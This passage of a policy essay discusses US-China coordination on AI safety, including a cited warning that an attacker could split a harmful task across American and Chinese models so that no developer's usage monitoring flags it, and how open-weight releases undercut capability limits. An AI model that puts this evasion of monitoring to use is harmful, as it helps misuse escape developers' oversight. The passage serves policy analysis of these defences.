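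Chan warns that a skilled attacker could split a task between American and Chinese models, so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious. Neither government can solve this problem alone, so he suggests that the two countries consider common safety protocols and share information about suspicious patterns of use. That would help with models offered through an API, but an attacker who ran part of the task on downloaded weights would leave no record of that part with any developer.

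If American companies paused for longer than their lead and Chinese companies kept developing and publishing models, the strongest model in the world might be one that anyone could download on the day it came out. Defenders would then lose the head start they now get from early access to closed models.

The form of the limit also matters. If the two governments adopted DeepSeek's own test, they would allow any model weaker than the best open-weight one. A developer in a third country could then raise the limit for everyone by releasing a stronger open-weight model, and no later agreement could lower it. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would avoid this, but companies that obeyed it would lose customers to a stronger model they were not allowed to match.
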